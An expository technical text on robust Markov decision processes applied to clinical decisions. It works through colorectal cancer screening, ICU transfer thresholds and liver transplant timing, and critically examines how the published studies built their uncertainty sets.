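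They turn the map into a model in which each town is a state and transitions follow the roads. The traveler begins in the starting town and earns a reward of 1 for every period spent there, and nothing elsewhere. The traveler has no decisions to make, so there is only one policy. Nature may choose any transition probabilities that sum to 1 over the departures from each town and over the arrivals at each town. The condition on arrivals links the rows of the transition matrix.

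Nature lowers the value by keeping the traveler away from the starting town, but the condition on arrivals forces the traveler to spend equal time, in the long run, in all the towns reachable from the start. The average time between visits to the start therefore equals the number of those towns, which is at most N. Because of discounting, regular returns have the lowest value for a given average. With γ = 0.97, a return every ten periods has a total value of 3.81, while returns after 5 or 15 periods with equal probability have a total value of 3.94. So the value cannot fall below 1/(1 − γᴺ), and it reaches that bound only if every return takes exactly N periods, which is possible only if the map contains a complete tour. An algorithm that computes the worst case could therefore also determine whether a tour exists.

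Every constraint in this construction is linear, so replacing curved sets with polyhedral ones does not help. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* also notes that the worst table can lie in the interior of a linked set, so checking only the extreme values of a shared parameter may not find it.

These results concern linked sets in general, and a particular clinical model may still be easy to solve. If two rows share one unknown relative risk and everything else is known, the analyst can evaluate the policy at 100 values of that risk. With five shared parameters, trying 100 values of each would require 10¹⁰ evaluations.

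### Factor sets

Factor sets allow a limited kind of linkage without becoming hard to compute. Each row is a fixed mixture of a few uncertain factors, and each factor is itself a probability distribution over the next states:

T(s, s′) = Σ u_k(s) × w_k(s′), with the sum over the factors k.

The weights u_k(s) are known, non-negative and sum to 1 for each state. In matrix form, T = U Wᵀ, where U now stands for the table of weights and the columns of W are the factors. Nature picks each factor w_k from that factor's own set, independently of the other factors, and every row of T that uses the factor changes with it. If each state has its own factor, the uncertainty set for T is an ordinary rectangular set.

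With a reward r(s) that depends only on the current state, the recursion becomes

v⁻(s) = r(s) + γ Σ u_k(s) × ( min over w_k of Σ w_k(s′) v⁻(s′) ).

The minimum in parentheses does not depend on s. Since the weights are non-negative, the version of a factor that is worst for one row is worst for every row that uses it. The minimizing rows therefore form one permitted table, and the proof for rectangular sets still applies. The argument would fail if the reward also depended on the next state in a way that differed between rows, because two rows that share a factor could then rank the next states differently.

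Factor sets therefore can't represent some links, such as the one in the clotting example, where the same change in x helps one group and harms the other. Factor sets suit cases where rows get better or worse together, for example when a disease is more aggressive than estimated at every stage.

Linking rows through shared factors does not by itself raise the worst case of a fixed policy. Even if nature could choose a separate version of each factor for every row, it would choose the same version everywhere, because one version is worst for all of them. The advantage of factor sets is in estimation. Suppose the ward adds a Medium state whose row is half the High row and half a known recovery pattern without emergencies. The estimated chance of an emergency in Medium is then 0.05, and the interval of ±0.051 in High becomes ±0.025 in Medium. Estimating Medium separately from 200 patient-periods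 would give an interval of ±0.037. But the narrower interval relies on the assumption that the weights are exactly one half each.

Goh and colleagues use factor sets to compute the worst case of a given policy. Later researchers extended them to choosing a policy, and Grand-Clément and colleagues fitted the factors to hospital records.

### The worst case of colorectal cancer screening

Goh and colleagues developed their method to compare screening strategies for colorectal cancer. A fecal immunochemical test (FIT), which looks for hidden blood in the stool, costs $22, compared with $920 for a colonoscopy. It is less accurate than a colonoscopy, and there was little evidence about its accuracy. Published estimates of its sensitivity for large polyps ranged from 20% to 67%.

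The working paper compares three fixed policies: no screening, FIT every year, and colonoscopy every ten years. The model follows people in yearly steps from age 50 to at most 100, with a discount rate of 3%. It has 11 health states, from normal through small and large polyps to three stages of cancer, treatment and death. Combining these with test schedules and surveillance gives more than 15,000 states. Goh and colleagues used the published 95% intervals for each test's accuracy as the uncertainty set. Where several studies measured the same quantity, they weighted the studies equally, so each affected row is a fixed mixture of several uncertain factors.

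Blanc and den Hertog, in *On Markov Chains with Uncertain Data*, earlier computed such bounds for interval uncertainty by linear programming. For the screening model, one such linear program did not fit in the memory of a large server. Policy iteration with the sorting procedure finished in fewer than ten rounds each time.

| Strategy | Discounted life expectancy in years (range) | Discounted cost in dollars (range) |
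|---|---|---|
| No screening | 19.069 (19.069–19.069) | 2,975 (2,975–2,975) |
| Colonoscopy every ten years | 19.143 (19.140–19.145) | 3,875 (3,833–3,926) |
| FIT every year | 19.150 (19.142–19.153) | 2,324 (2,043–2,621) |

FIT in its worst case still costs over $1,200 less per person than colonoscopy in its best case. The ranges for life expectancy overlap, so the data do not show which test extends life more. Colonoscopy has a clear advantage in localized cancer, with 938 to 1,062 people diagnosed per 100,000, compared with 1,270 to 1,896 under FIT. For the two more advanced stages, the ranges overlap.

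Goh and colleagues also bound the total cost per expected year of life. They search for the number β at which the minimum of cost − β × life-years is zero. Finding that minimum is an ordinary worst-case problem with a modified reward, and the resulting β is the smallest possible ratio. Dividing the minimum cost by the maximum life expectancy could give a ratio that no single table produces, because different tables may produce the two extremes. The ratio comes to $122 for FIT (107 to 137) and $202 for colonoscopy (200 to 205). Life expectancy hardly varies here, so dividing the extremes would have given practically the same range for FIT, and the ratio is essentially a comparison of costs.

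The ranges for no screening have zero width because the model treats polyp growth and cancer progression as exactly known. The ranges therefore cover only uncertainty about the tests.

The model also assumes that repeated tests are independent, which favors a yearly test because a polyp missed one year is no harder to detect the next. Goh and colleagues therefore let FIT permanently miss a share of the polyps and cancers that its first test misses. Even if that share is 100%, FIT costs at most about $172 per expected year of life, still below the lowest figure for colonoscopy.

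The ranges so far rest on separate 95% intervals. To obtain 95% simultaneous coverage, Goh and colleagues divided the 5% error among 30,000 uncertain parameters. Under a normal approximation, each interval then extends about 4.8 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With these wider intervals, FIT remains cheaper per expected year of life for shares of up to about 70%. The only estimate they found of this share, for large polyps, was about 74%, just outside that range. The correction is probably much too strict, because their list of inputs contains only 18 estimates with ranges, and most of the 30,000 parameters must repeat these. Correcting for 18 intervals would require only about 3.0 standard errors on either side.

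The working paper concludes that FIT is "highly cost-effective" relative to colonoscopy. In the published version, Goh, Bayati and colleagues (2018) say only that FIT could be cost-effective, which the evidence supports better.

### Faster algorithms and the limits of linkage

For a fixed policy and interval sets, the sorting procedure is fast enough for most clinical models. Curved sets take more work, because each update requires solving a small optimization problem in every state. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) reduce these updates to a few projections. Each projection considers the rows that bring the average down to a given level and finds the one closest to the estimate. Their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and are often only a logarithmic factor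 slower than solving an ordinary MDP. They also allow links between the errors of different actions in the same state, but these links matter only for choosing a policy, since a fixed policy uses one action per state.

The options for linking different states are more limited. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and coauthors that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which a state-by-state recursion works for all rewards. Factor sets are compatible with this result because they restrict the rewards.

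Another way to make a rectangular set less pessimistic is to limit how many states can deviate from their estimates at once, as *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) does. If nature must fix its deviations in advance, deciding whether any policy can guarantee a given value is NP-hard, even when the probabilities in each state can vary only along a single line. Limits within a single row, such as an uncertainty budget, do not cause this difficulty.

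Instead of computing a single minimum, an analyst can find the probabilities for which a conclusion holds. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) develops a method for identifying exactly which parameter values satisfy a given inequality. For the ward, a short calculation is enough to show that waiting beats operating early as long as emergencies make up less than about 29% of the exits from High.

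## Choosing a policy for its worst case, and when this means treating earlier

In the ward, the worst case of waiting in High, 0.793, is below the 0.85 that an early operation is worth. A hospital that ranks policies by their worst cases therefore operates, although the nominal model favors waiting. The robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case performance, so it solves the max-min problem:

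max over π of ( min over P in U of R(π, P) ).

The analyst can compare two policies by computing the worst case of each. But a model with 20 states and two actions has more than a million policies, so larger models need a recursion.

### Robust value iteration

Suppose the uncertainty set contains a separate set of rows U(s, a) for each state and action, as it does when the analyst computes intervals row by row. The best worst-case values then satisfy

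V(s) = max over a of ( min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ) ).

This is the Bellman equation with one extra step. For each action, the analyst finds the worst row, using the sorting procedure if the set consists of intervals, and then chooses the action with the highest result. Robust value iteration starts from any guess and repeats this calculation. It has the same guaranteed rate of convergence as the recursion for a fixed policy, because taking a maximum over actions cannot widen the gap between two guesses.

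Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a stopping rule. If a round changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the values are within ε of the exact solution, and the policy computed from them has a worst case within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. With γ = 0.97, an ε of about 0.00015 keeps that gap within 0.01 QALYs, so the analyst can stop once no value changes by more than 0.0000046.

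In the ward, the recursion converges to V(High) = 0.85 and V(Low) = 0.994. If the staff wait one more period in High and then operate on patients still there, the worst-case value is 0.829, so even a short delay is worse than operating at once.

### The saddle point

Nature moves second in the max-min problem, which looks like an advantage. If nature had to move first, the hospital could choose the best policy for the probabilities it saw, and it could never do worse. But when each state and action has its own set of rows, the order makes no difference:

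max over π of min over P of R(π, P) = min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

This is because the worst row for an action depends only on the values of the next states, not on whether the hospital chooses that action. Nature can therefore fix all its rows in advance without making the worst case any less severe.

There is therefore a saddle point, a policy π* and a table P* such that P* is a worst table for π* and π* is optimal in the ordinary MDP with probabilities P*. The robust policy is thus an optimal policy for one pessimistic model, and clinicians can inspect that model and judge whether they believe it. In the ward, they would have to judge whether emergencies could really make up 40% of the exits from High.

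Not every worst table for the robust policy gives a saddle point. If the staff always operate in High, the row for waiting is never used, so the nominal row is as bad for this policy as any other. But operating is not optimal in the nominal model. An analyst who wants to show clinicians the pessimistic model should therefore take it from the recursion, which finds the worst row for every action, including those the robust policy never takes.

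### When choosing at random helps

When each action has its own set, the hospital cannot improve its worst case by choosing treatments at random. Every action can have its worst row at the same time, so the worst case of a random mixture is the weighted average of the actions' worst cases. That average cannot exceed the largest of them, so a deterministic policy is enough.

Randomizing can help when one unknown quantity affects several actions in the same state. Suppose an infection has two strains, drug A cures only the first and drug B only the second, and the first strain's share is between 30% and 70%. Either drug alone cures 30% of patients in the worst case. A hospital that assigns the drugs by coin toss cures 50% whatever the share is, because the two drugs' cure rates always add up to 100%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that such a mixture never needs more than one action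 beyond the number of free uncertain parameters in the state.

Learning from results can help even more. In an example from the same notes, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the decision maker does not know which is which. The choice recurs every two periods. With γ = 0.97, tossing a coin every time guarantees a value of 8.2. Tossing it only the first time, seeing where the chosen action leads, and then always taking the good action guarantees 15.9, out of a possible 16.4. This works because the transition probabilities, though unknown, stay the same throughout.

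If the errors in different states are independent, neither complication arises in choosing between waiting and a treatment of known value, because only the value of waiting is uncertain.

### Two theorems on transfer to intensive care

*Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies* (Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines when to move ward patients to intensive care before they crash, meaning deteriorate so suddenly that they need an emergency transfer. The preprint contains two theorems about the robust policy.

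In the model, each patient has a severity score from 1 to n. Every six hours, the staff either transfer the patient, which ends the process with a fixed reward, or keep the patient on the ward. A patient who stays may move to any other score, crash, recover and go home, or die. Recovery on the ward has a higher reward than early transfer, which uses an intensive care bed, and early transfer has a higher reward than a crash.

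The first theorem states that some robust policy is a threshold policy, one that transfers every patient at or above a certain score. It requires four conditions:

1. Recovering and going home after one more period is worth at least as much as staying on the ward forever.
2. The expected reward from leaving the ward in the next period does not rise with severity. This is the sum of the rewards for recovery, crash and death, each multiplied by its probability.
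3. The probability of still being on the ward next period falls fast enough from each score to the next. The ratio of the two probabilities must be no higher than the ratio of the total reward for transfer to the total reward for recovering after one period.
4. Every table in the uncertainty set satisfies conditions 2 and 3.

The third condition is the most demanding. If transfer is worth 95% as much as a quick recovery, the probability of remaining on the ward must fall by at least 5% with every step in severity. Over ten scores, it must fall by at least 37% in total. Grand-Clément and colleagues report that the condition holds in their data and also give a weaker but less intuitive condition that can replace the second and third.

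Under these conditions, if transfer is the better choice at one score, it is also the better choice at all higher scores. A patient who remains on the ward is worth at least as much as a transfer, since the staff can still transfer the patient later, and at most as much as a quick recovery. By condition 3, the patients who remain contribute no more to the value of waiting at a higher score than at the score just below it, even if those at the higher score have the greatest possible value and those at the lower score the least. By condition 2, the patients who leave contribute no more either. The value of waiting therefore never rises with severity, while the reward for transfer is the same at every score.

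This proves that the optimal policy has a threshold for any single table that satisfies the conditions. The robust policy also has a threshold because, by the saddle point, it is optimal for one table in the set, and by condition 4 that table satisfies the conditions. Grand-Clément and colleagues use a factor set rather than independent rows, but a saddle point and a deterministic robust policy also exist for factor sets.

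When condition 2 fails, the optimal policy can transfer the healthier patients and leave the sicker ones where they are. This happens in a two-score example in which the sicker patients have better prospects on leaving the ward.

According to the second theorem, the robust threshold is no higher than the nominal one, so the robust policy transfers at least as many patients. If the nominal policy transfers patients with a certain score, then waiting at that score is worth no more than transfer at the point estimates. In the worst case, waiting is worth the same or less, while the reward for transfer is unchanged, so the robust policy transfers these patients too. The same argument works for any table in the set, so the robust policy transfers at least as early as the policy that is optimal for that table.

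The preprint states this theorem with a strict inequality, but its proof gives only a weak one. The strict version cannot hold in general, because no lower threshold exists when the nominal policy already transfers everyone, and the two policies usually coincide when the uncertainty set is very small.

### Which action is uncertain

The robust policy in Zhang and colleagues' diabetes model also starts insulin earlier, but this does not show that uncertainty is always a reason to treat early. The proof of the second theorem relies on the fixed reward for transfer. The same effect occurs in investment decisions. *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2019) explains that ambiguity about the probabilities makes investors act sooner because it lowers the worst-case value of waiting but leaves the payoff from acting unchanged. *Risk, uncertainty, and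 option exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2011) shows that ambiguity can hasten or delay action, depending on whether the payoff from continuing or the payoff from stopping is more ambiguous.

In the ward example, the robust choice can reverse if the value of operating early is also uncertain. So far, we have treated that value, 0.85, as exact. Suppose instead that it is an estimate from 100 patients, 85 of whom survived. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for survival then starts at about 0.76, below the worst case of 0.793 for waiting, so the robust choice is to wait. Widening the normal-approximation intervals to give 95% simultaneous coverage for both actions leads to the same choice, with worst cases of 0.790 for waiting and 0.761 for operating. If 340 of 400 patients had survived the operation, the Clopper–Pearson interval would start at about 0.81, and the robust choice would again be to operate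 early.

These cases use the same estimates and differ only in the number of surgical records. When waiting has the higher nominal value, the robust choice is to treat only if the worst-case deterioration of waiting exceeds that of treatment by more than the nominal margin. In the ward, the margin is 0.021 and waiting has a deterioration of 0.078. If the operation's value is exact, its deterioration is zero, so the hospital should operate. With 100 surgical patients, the operation's deterioration is 0.085, which is larger than that of waiting, so the hospital should wait.

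Hospitals usually have fewer records of a new treatment than of the care it would replace. A worst-case analysis that allows for error in the estimates for both will therefore tend to favor the existing care, which may mean treating later. An analysis that treats the new treatment's results as exact will tend to favor the new treatment, and so may recommend treating earlier, regardless of how well that treatment works.

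In the intensive care model, the reward for transfer is also uncertain because, as Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge, it should depend on the policy. A policy that transfers many patients fills the unit and makes each transfer less beneficial. The theorem keeps the reward fixed, so only their hospital simulations, which limit the number of beds, can test for this effect.

### Living-donor liver transplantation

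In *Living-Donor Liver Transplantation Timing Under Ambiguous Health State Transition Probabilities*, Kaufman, Schaefer and Roberts (2017) solved the max-min problem of deciding each day whether to wait or accept a transplant from a willing living donor. To their knowledge, an abridged version of the paper from 2011 was the first application of robust MDPs in health care.

The model groups MELD scores from 6 to 40 into 18 states. The transition probabilities come from a single transplant center in Pittsburgh. For patients with hepatitis B or C, the center's records contain 233,817 daily observations, but the most severe state has only 142, including 14 deaths. Life expectancy after a transplant comes from a much larger national data set, and Kaufman and colleagues treat it as exact.

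Their uncertainty set for each row contains every p with

Σ p(s′) ln( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ) ≤ β,

where β is a chi-square quantile divided by twice the number of observations. The left-hand side is the relative entropy, with p and p̂ in the opposite roles from those in the likelihood region. For moderate errors this hardly matters. In the ward, this set gives waiting a worst case of 0.808, compared with 0.806 for the likelihood region. However, a relative-entropy set of this form keeps every unseen transition at probability zero.

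Kaufman and colleagues prove that as the sets grow, the robust policy calls for a transplant in every state where it did before, and possibly in more. A larger set can only lower the best worst-case value in each state, but that value can't fall below the transplant reward, because a transplant is always available. Where the value equals the transplant reward, it stays there, so a transplant remains optimal. The proof doesn't require ordering conditions, which are needed only to guarantee a threshold, and every policy in the case study had a threshold anyway.

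The robust thresholds were much lower than the nominal ones. Across 49 combinations of patient type and donor liver in the hepatitis group, the average threshold was a MELD score of 26.8 in the nominal model and 18.8 in the robust model with 95% confidence for each row. In the other disease group, which includes alcoholic liver disease, the averages were 17.1 and 12.8.

For one typical combination, the threshold fell from 26 to 18. Kaufman and colleagues note that 18 is also the lowest score at which the records contain a death. The two scores probably match because even the worst case cannot include added deaths at scores below 18, so waiting there remains fairly safe.

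They then tested the policies by simulation, taking the estimated probabilities as the truth. They drew thousands of new data sets of the original size, computed both policies from each, and evaluated them under the true probabilities. The table shows the results for the same combination, for which the optimal threshold is 26.

| Policy | Average threshold | Average loss of life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
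| Nominal | 27.2 | 0.13% |
| Robust, 0.5% confidence per row | 24.0 | 2.06% |
| Robust, 5% | 22.4 | 3.95% |
| Robust, 50% | 20.4 | 7.16% |
| Robust, 95% | 19.0 | 9.91% |
| Robust, 99.5% | 18.4 | 11.23% |

From a starting score of 6, the best policy gives 2,768 discounted days of life. The nominal policy loses fewer than 4 of those days on average, and the robust policy at 95% loses about 275. Across the 49 combinations, the robust policy at 95% did at least as well as the nominal one in no more than 2.7% of the simulated data sets.

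A robust policy gives up some average performance for a better worst case, so it is expected to do worse in this comparison, but the size of the loss is harder to justify. Each of the 18 rows has a 95% confidence set. If the rows are independent, the chance that all 18 sets contain the true values is only about 40%, so the sets do not support a 95% guarantee. The loss is large because the worst case allows all 18 rows to take their worst values at once, and because small daily errors accumulate over years of waiting.

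Lowering the confidence level narrows the uncertainty set less than one might expect. For a row with nine possible next states, a set with 0.5% confidence is still about 30% as wide as one with 95% confidence.

The simulation may understate the nominal policy's losses. Researchers had smoothed the MELD scores and filled in missing values, so the daily observations are not independent, and the real sampling error is probably larger than in the simulation. But even with a fifth of the data, the nominal policy lost only 1.26% on average, compared with 10.25% for the robust policy at 95% confidence.

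In another test, Kaufman and colleagues added the same small daily probability to the worst recorded transition in every row, and the robust policy performed better once this addition reached 0.0008. However, a daily risk of 0.0008 compounds to about 25% over a year. The test also shifts well-documented states as much as those with few observations. The simulation is better evidence of the effect of sampling error.

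Kaufman and colleagues also compared the policies with the decisions of 693 patients who had received a living-donor transplant. They define a patient's implied confidence level as the lowest confidence level at which the robust policy would transplant at the patient's actual score. In the combination above, a transplant at a score of 20 has an implied level of 15.9%. The implied level measures how cautious about the probabilities a decision-maker would have to be to choose that timing, if such caution were the only reason for it.

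About 80% of the patients had their transplant at a lower score than the nominal threshold. For 26.7% of all patients, the implied confidence level was at most 99.9%. Another 53.5% had theirs even earlier than the robust policy at 99.9% would recommend. Kaufman and colleagues have no evidence that patients or surgeons reason this way, and they suggest that many transplants may happen too soon. The model's objective could also partly explain the difference, because it counts a day with end-stage liver disease as a full day of life. Weighting days by their quality would probably favor earlier transplants.

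Uncertainty about survival after the transplant cannot explain these early decisions, because it would favor later transplants. If the model included it, the worst case would be the lowest plausible survival, which has much the same effect as a poorer donor liver. For the patient type in the example, going from the best to the worst donor liver raises the nominal threshold from 26 to 28 and the robust threshold from 18 to 20.

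## The Kaiser Permanente study of early transfers to intensive care

Grand-Clément and colleagues simulated a whole hospital to find out how a limited number of intensive care beds affects the case for early transfers. They used records from Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California.

### The earlier study of the same records

Hu, Chan and colleagues had already used these records in *An Examination of Early Transfers to the ICU* to estimate how much early transfers to the intensive care unit (ICU) help. Simply comparing death rates would be misleading because doctors transfer the sickest patients. Of the patients who went to the ICU, 9.5% died in the hospital, compared with 2.2% of those who never went.

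Hu and colleagues therefore used the unit's occupancy as an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of treatment without otherwise affecting the outcome. A full unit makes a ward patient less likely to get a bed but does not make the patient sicker. The researchers restricted the analysis to the night, when occupancy has a stronger effect on admissions, and matched patients who were otherwise similar but faced very different occupancy.

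They then used the estimates in a simulation of patient flow. Admitting the most severely ill patients early could reduce mortality without increasing congestion. Transferring too many could worsen outcomes, because a crowded unit discharges some patients early and more of them have to return.

### From hospital records to transition probabilities

Grand-Clément and colleagues asked how errors in the transition probabilities would change such results. Grand-Clément's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Robust and Interpretable Sequential Decision-Making for Healthcare*, describes the same study in detail. The study started with 296,381 hospitalizations. The researchers removed 11,463 with missing or inconsistent entries and 5,781 with a transfer between hospitals, then kept only medical patients who had come through the emergency department, which left 174,632 hospitalizations.

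The severity score comes from Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor, which estimates every six hours how likely a patient is to need intensive care or die on the ward within the next 12 hours. The researchers divided these estimates into ten severity scores and kept the highest-risk groups small to follow the sickest patients more closely. At any time, scores 1 to 5 each contain 15% to 20% of ward patients, and scores 6 to 10 each contain about 2%.

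The table of transition probabilities has 130 coefficients, arranged in ten rows and 13 columns. Each row is a score, and the columns are the ten scores a patient can have next, plus crash, recovery and death. Patients who never went to intensive care stayed 81 hours on average after their first score, or 13.5 periods. The table is therefore based on roughly two million patient-periods, compared with 200 in the ward example.

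The researchers computed 95% Sison–Glaz intervals for each row. Each interval in the row for score i runs from α below the estimate to 2α above it. α is 0.0004 for score 1, rises to 0.0015 for score 5, and is between 0.0043 and 0.0047 for scores 6 to 10.

The upper side of these intervals looks too long. In the Sison–Glaz formula, it exceeds the lower side by at most 2/m, where m is the number of patient-periods in the row. With tens of thousands of patient-periods, the two sides should be nearly equal. Doubling the upper side matters because it allows more deaths in the worst case.

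### Eight factors for ten rows

To link the errors in different rows, Grand-Clément and colleagues used a factor set. They had to find both the factors and the weights from the estimated table T⁰. This is a nonnegative matrix factorization, the problem of choosing a table of weights U and a table of factors W to minimize

‖T⁰ − U Wᵀ‖²,

the sum of the squared errors over all 130 coefficients, with no negative entries in either table.

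The problem can have many local minima, so the researchers started the algorithm from a million random points and kept the best solution. They chose eight factors because that was the fewest for which they found a solution with every coefficient inside its interval. With seven factors, 10 coefficients fell outside their intervals, and with six, 54 did.

The eight-factor table is close to the original, with an average error of 0.0006 and a maximum of 0.0074. The largest relative error is 34%, for the rare jump from score 3 to score 9, which has a probability of 0.00073 in the original table and 0.00049 in the factorized one. An error of 0.0074 is larger than any α, so it can fit only on the doubled upper side of an interval, and eight factors would have failed the test if both sides had been the same length.

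Eight factors also link the rows only loosely, because once the weights are fixed, the factors still have 96 free probabilities, compared with 120 in a table with ten unrelated rows.

### Three uncertainty sets

The study compares three sets.

| Set | Center | Permitted deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow factor set | Factorized table | From −0.0004 to +0.0008 for every coefficient of every factor |
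| Resampled factor set | Factorized table | A multiple of the spread of each factor coefficient across 10,000 simulated tables |
| Rectangular set | Original estimates | From −α to +2α, with a separate α for each score |

The narrow factor set applies the smallest α, which is the one for score 1, to all the factors. For the resampled factor set, the researchers drew 10,000 tables uniformly from the intervals, computed the factors of each, and measured how much each factor coefficient varied. The rectangular set uses the intervals directly.

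### Results for a single patient

The single-patient model assigns a reward of 5,000 to recovery on the ward, 3,800 to recovery after an early transfer and 3,200 to recovery after a crash. Deaths receive between 200 and 600, and each period on the ward receives 100. The discount factor is 0.95 per period. Grand-Clément acknowledges that such rewards are notoriously hard to estimate, and chose these to reflect an order of preference.

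With these rewards, the nominal policy transfers patients with a score of 6 or more. For all three sets, the robust policy transfers those with a score of 5 or more, which agrees with the theorem. Because 16.9% of ward patients have a score of 5, the share of patients at or above the threshold rises from 10.2% to 27.1%.

The threshold also depends heavily on the rewards. When the researchers varied the reward for recovery after an early transfer by about 5% in either direction, the robust policy's worst-case mortality in the narrow set ranged from 4.8% to 5.7%, mainly because its threshold changed. A small change in a value judgment can therefore move the threshold at least as far as the statistical uncertainty does.

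### Results for the whole hospital

The hospital simulation follows all patients at once. Some arrive on the ward, while others go directly to intensive care. The staff transfer a ward patient early only if an intensive care bed is free. If a patient crashes when the unit is full, the patient closest to leaving it goes back to the ward to make room. The patient sent back then has a higher risk of needing intensive care again.

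The simulation takes a couple of hours for each policy, and its results include mortality, length of stay and occupancy, so using it to search for the worst table would take a great deal of computing time. Grand-Clément and colleagues instead computed the worst table for each threshold policy in the single-patient model and then ran the hospital simulation with that table. For comparison, they ran the simulation with 20 tables drawn at random from within the intervals.

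| Transition probabilities | Change in mortality | Change in length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Random tables, average | 3.84% | 1.04% |
| Random tables, largest | 8.82% | 2.79% |
| Worst tables, narrow factor set | +18% to +23% | up to +2.5% |
| Worst tables, resampled factor set | +40% to +50% | up to +5.0% |
| Worst tables, rectangular set | +40% to +50% | up to +5.0% |

All changes are relative to the nominal result. The averages for the random tables are for the policy without early transfers, which had the highest averages, and they include changes in either direction. Of the 20 random tables, 12 gave better results than the nominal table and 8 gave worse ones. A later section explains why random tables show so much less harm than the worst tables.

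The increases are large because small changes accumulate. In the narrow set, the chance of death can rise by up to 0.0008 in every six-hour period, which adds about one death per 100 patients over 13.5 periods. The simulated increase is similar. At a threshold of 5, the worst-case mortality in the narrow set is 5.1%, so an increase of 18% to 23% corresponds to 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

Early transfers reduced mortality in both the nominal model and the worst cases. Transferring patients with the five highest scores, about 10% of ward patients, did not significantly increase occupancy or the number of patients who had to leave the unit early. This agrees with what Hu and colleagues found earlier. Transferring more patients reduced mortality further but filled more beds. The results were similar when patients who needed a bed in a full unit had to wait for one instead of displacing someone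 else.

### A cap on occupancy reverses the recommendation

Uncertainty no longer favors more transfers when beds are limited. Grand-Clément gives the example of a hospital that wants average occupancy of the unit to be at most 72% and chooses the threshold with the lowest mortality within that limit. Using the nominal model, the hospital would choose a threshold of 5 and transfer 27.1% of patients. But with the worst table for this policy in the narrow set, occupancy would be 74.0%. A hospital that applies the limit to the worst case would instead choose a threshold of 6 and transfer 10.2% of patients, with a worst-case occupancy of 71.9%.

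Planning for the worst case thus lowers the threshold from 6 to 5 in the single-patient model but raises it from 5 to 6 in the hospital with a cap. In the single-patient model, a worse table lowers only the value of waiting, but in the hospital it also means more crashes. Patients who crash spend part of their stay in intensive care, and they stay in the hospital for 12.5 days on average, compared with 1.2 days for patients transferred early at a score of 5. More crashes therefore leave fewer beds for early transfers.

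The figure of 71.9% may belong to a different threshold. In the study's sensitivity analysis, the robust policies for the narrow set have worst-case occupancies of 75.4%, 74.0%, 72.3% and 71.9%. Since 74.0% is for a threshold of 5, the next figure, 72.3%, should be for a threshold of 6. That occupancy would be slightly over the limit, so the hospital would need a threshold of 7, which covers only 8.0% of patients. Either way, planning for the worst case leads to fewer transfers.

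In the narrow set, keeping to the limit raises worst-case mortality from 5.1%, at a threshold of 5, to 5.6% or 5.7% under the policy that replaces it. A hospital that could open a few extra beds during a bad period might reasonably prefer the lower threshold.

### Why these are not the hospital's worst cases

A table that minimizes a single patient's reward may not be the one that produces the most deaths in the hospital. The single-patient reward combines survival, time on the ward and use of intensive care, but omits the effect of one patient's transfer on others. Another table in the same set could therefore lead to higher mortality or occupancy. Apart from simulation error, the largest possible increase for a given set is at least as large as the simulated one.

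Using a different table for each policy also makes the policies harder to compare. In the rectangular set, worst-case occupancy falls when the threshold drops from 11 (no early transfers) to 8. Grand-Clément suggests that early transfers may really save beds for the sickest patients, but distrusts the result because the tables in this set are so extreme. They put the probability of recovery at its lower limit and the probability of death at its upper limit for all ten scores at once, which Grand-Clément considers unlikely.

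Factor sets do not prevent this kind of coordination, because the same version of a factor is worst for every row that uses it. A rectangular set with the same center and width as the narrow factor set would therefore have nearly the same worst case. The two worst cases could differ only where a factor contains probabilities too close to zero for nature to lower them by the full amount.

The study argues that the narrow set gives smaller increases than the rectangular one because of the links between rows, not the sizes of the sets, since the worst tables in both sets are about equally far from the original estimates. But much of that distance in the narrow set comes from the factorization, which hardly changes the hospital's results. A simpler explanation is that the rectangular set is wider. The deviations that nature can choose are more than ten times larger in the rectangular set for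 scores 6 to 10, and two to four times larger for scores 2 to 5.

### Why the sets do not give 95% bounds

The narrow set is much too small for the coverage that a 95% bound requires. It permits deviations of at most 0.0008 from the factorized table, but the original point estimates differ from that table by up to 0.0074, so the set does not contain them.

However, some of its tables lie outside the original intervals. The worst table for a threshold of 5 has five of its 130 coefficients slightly outside. The corresponding table from the resampled set has 20 outside, including the probability of staying at score 1, which is about 10α from its estimate when the interval's limit is 2α. Grand-Clément still regards these tables as plausible because most coefficients stay within their limits, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

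The resampled set has a more basic problem. Its half-width for each factor coefficient is

1.96 × σ / √q,

where σ is the standard deviation of the coefficient across the simulated tables and q = 10,000 is the number of those tables. Dividing by √q gives the precision of an average over simulations, and the thesis uses the same formula correctly elsewhere for average rewards. Here it makes the width depend on computing time. With a million simulated tables instead of 10,000, the set would be about ten times narrower, although the hospital would have no more data about its patients.

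Removing the division would not give a useful set either. For the probability of staying at score 1 to move by 10α, or 0.004, at least one factor coefficient must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.16 across the simulated tables. Its interval of 1.96 standard deviations would then extend more than 0.3 in each direction. This suggests that the records determine the ten rows well but the individual factors poorly. A better method would draw new samples of patients, compute a table from each, and build the set from the variation in the rows.

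Grand-Clément expects the true worst case to lie between the worst cases for the narrow and resampled sets. The way the two sets were built gives no statistical reason to expect this.

### The increases are too large for sampling error

The rectangular set uses the intervals unchanged, but their equal widths suit common outcomes much better than rare ones. Suppose the row for score 3 is estimated from 400,000 patient-periods, about what its share of patients implies, and 160 of them ended in death. The estimated risk of death is then 0.0004, and a Clopper–Pearson interval with a Bonferroni correction for 13 outcomes would have an upper limit of about 0.0005. The study's interval for this row extends 0.0020 above the estimate, to 0.0024, which would mean 960 deaths instead of 160.

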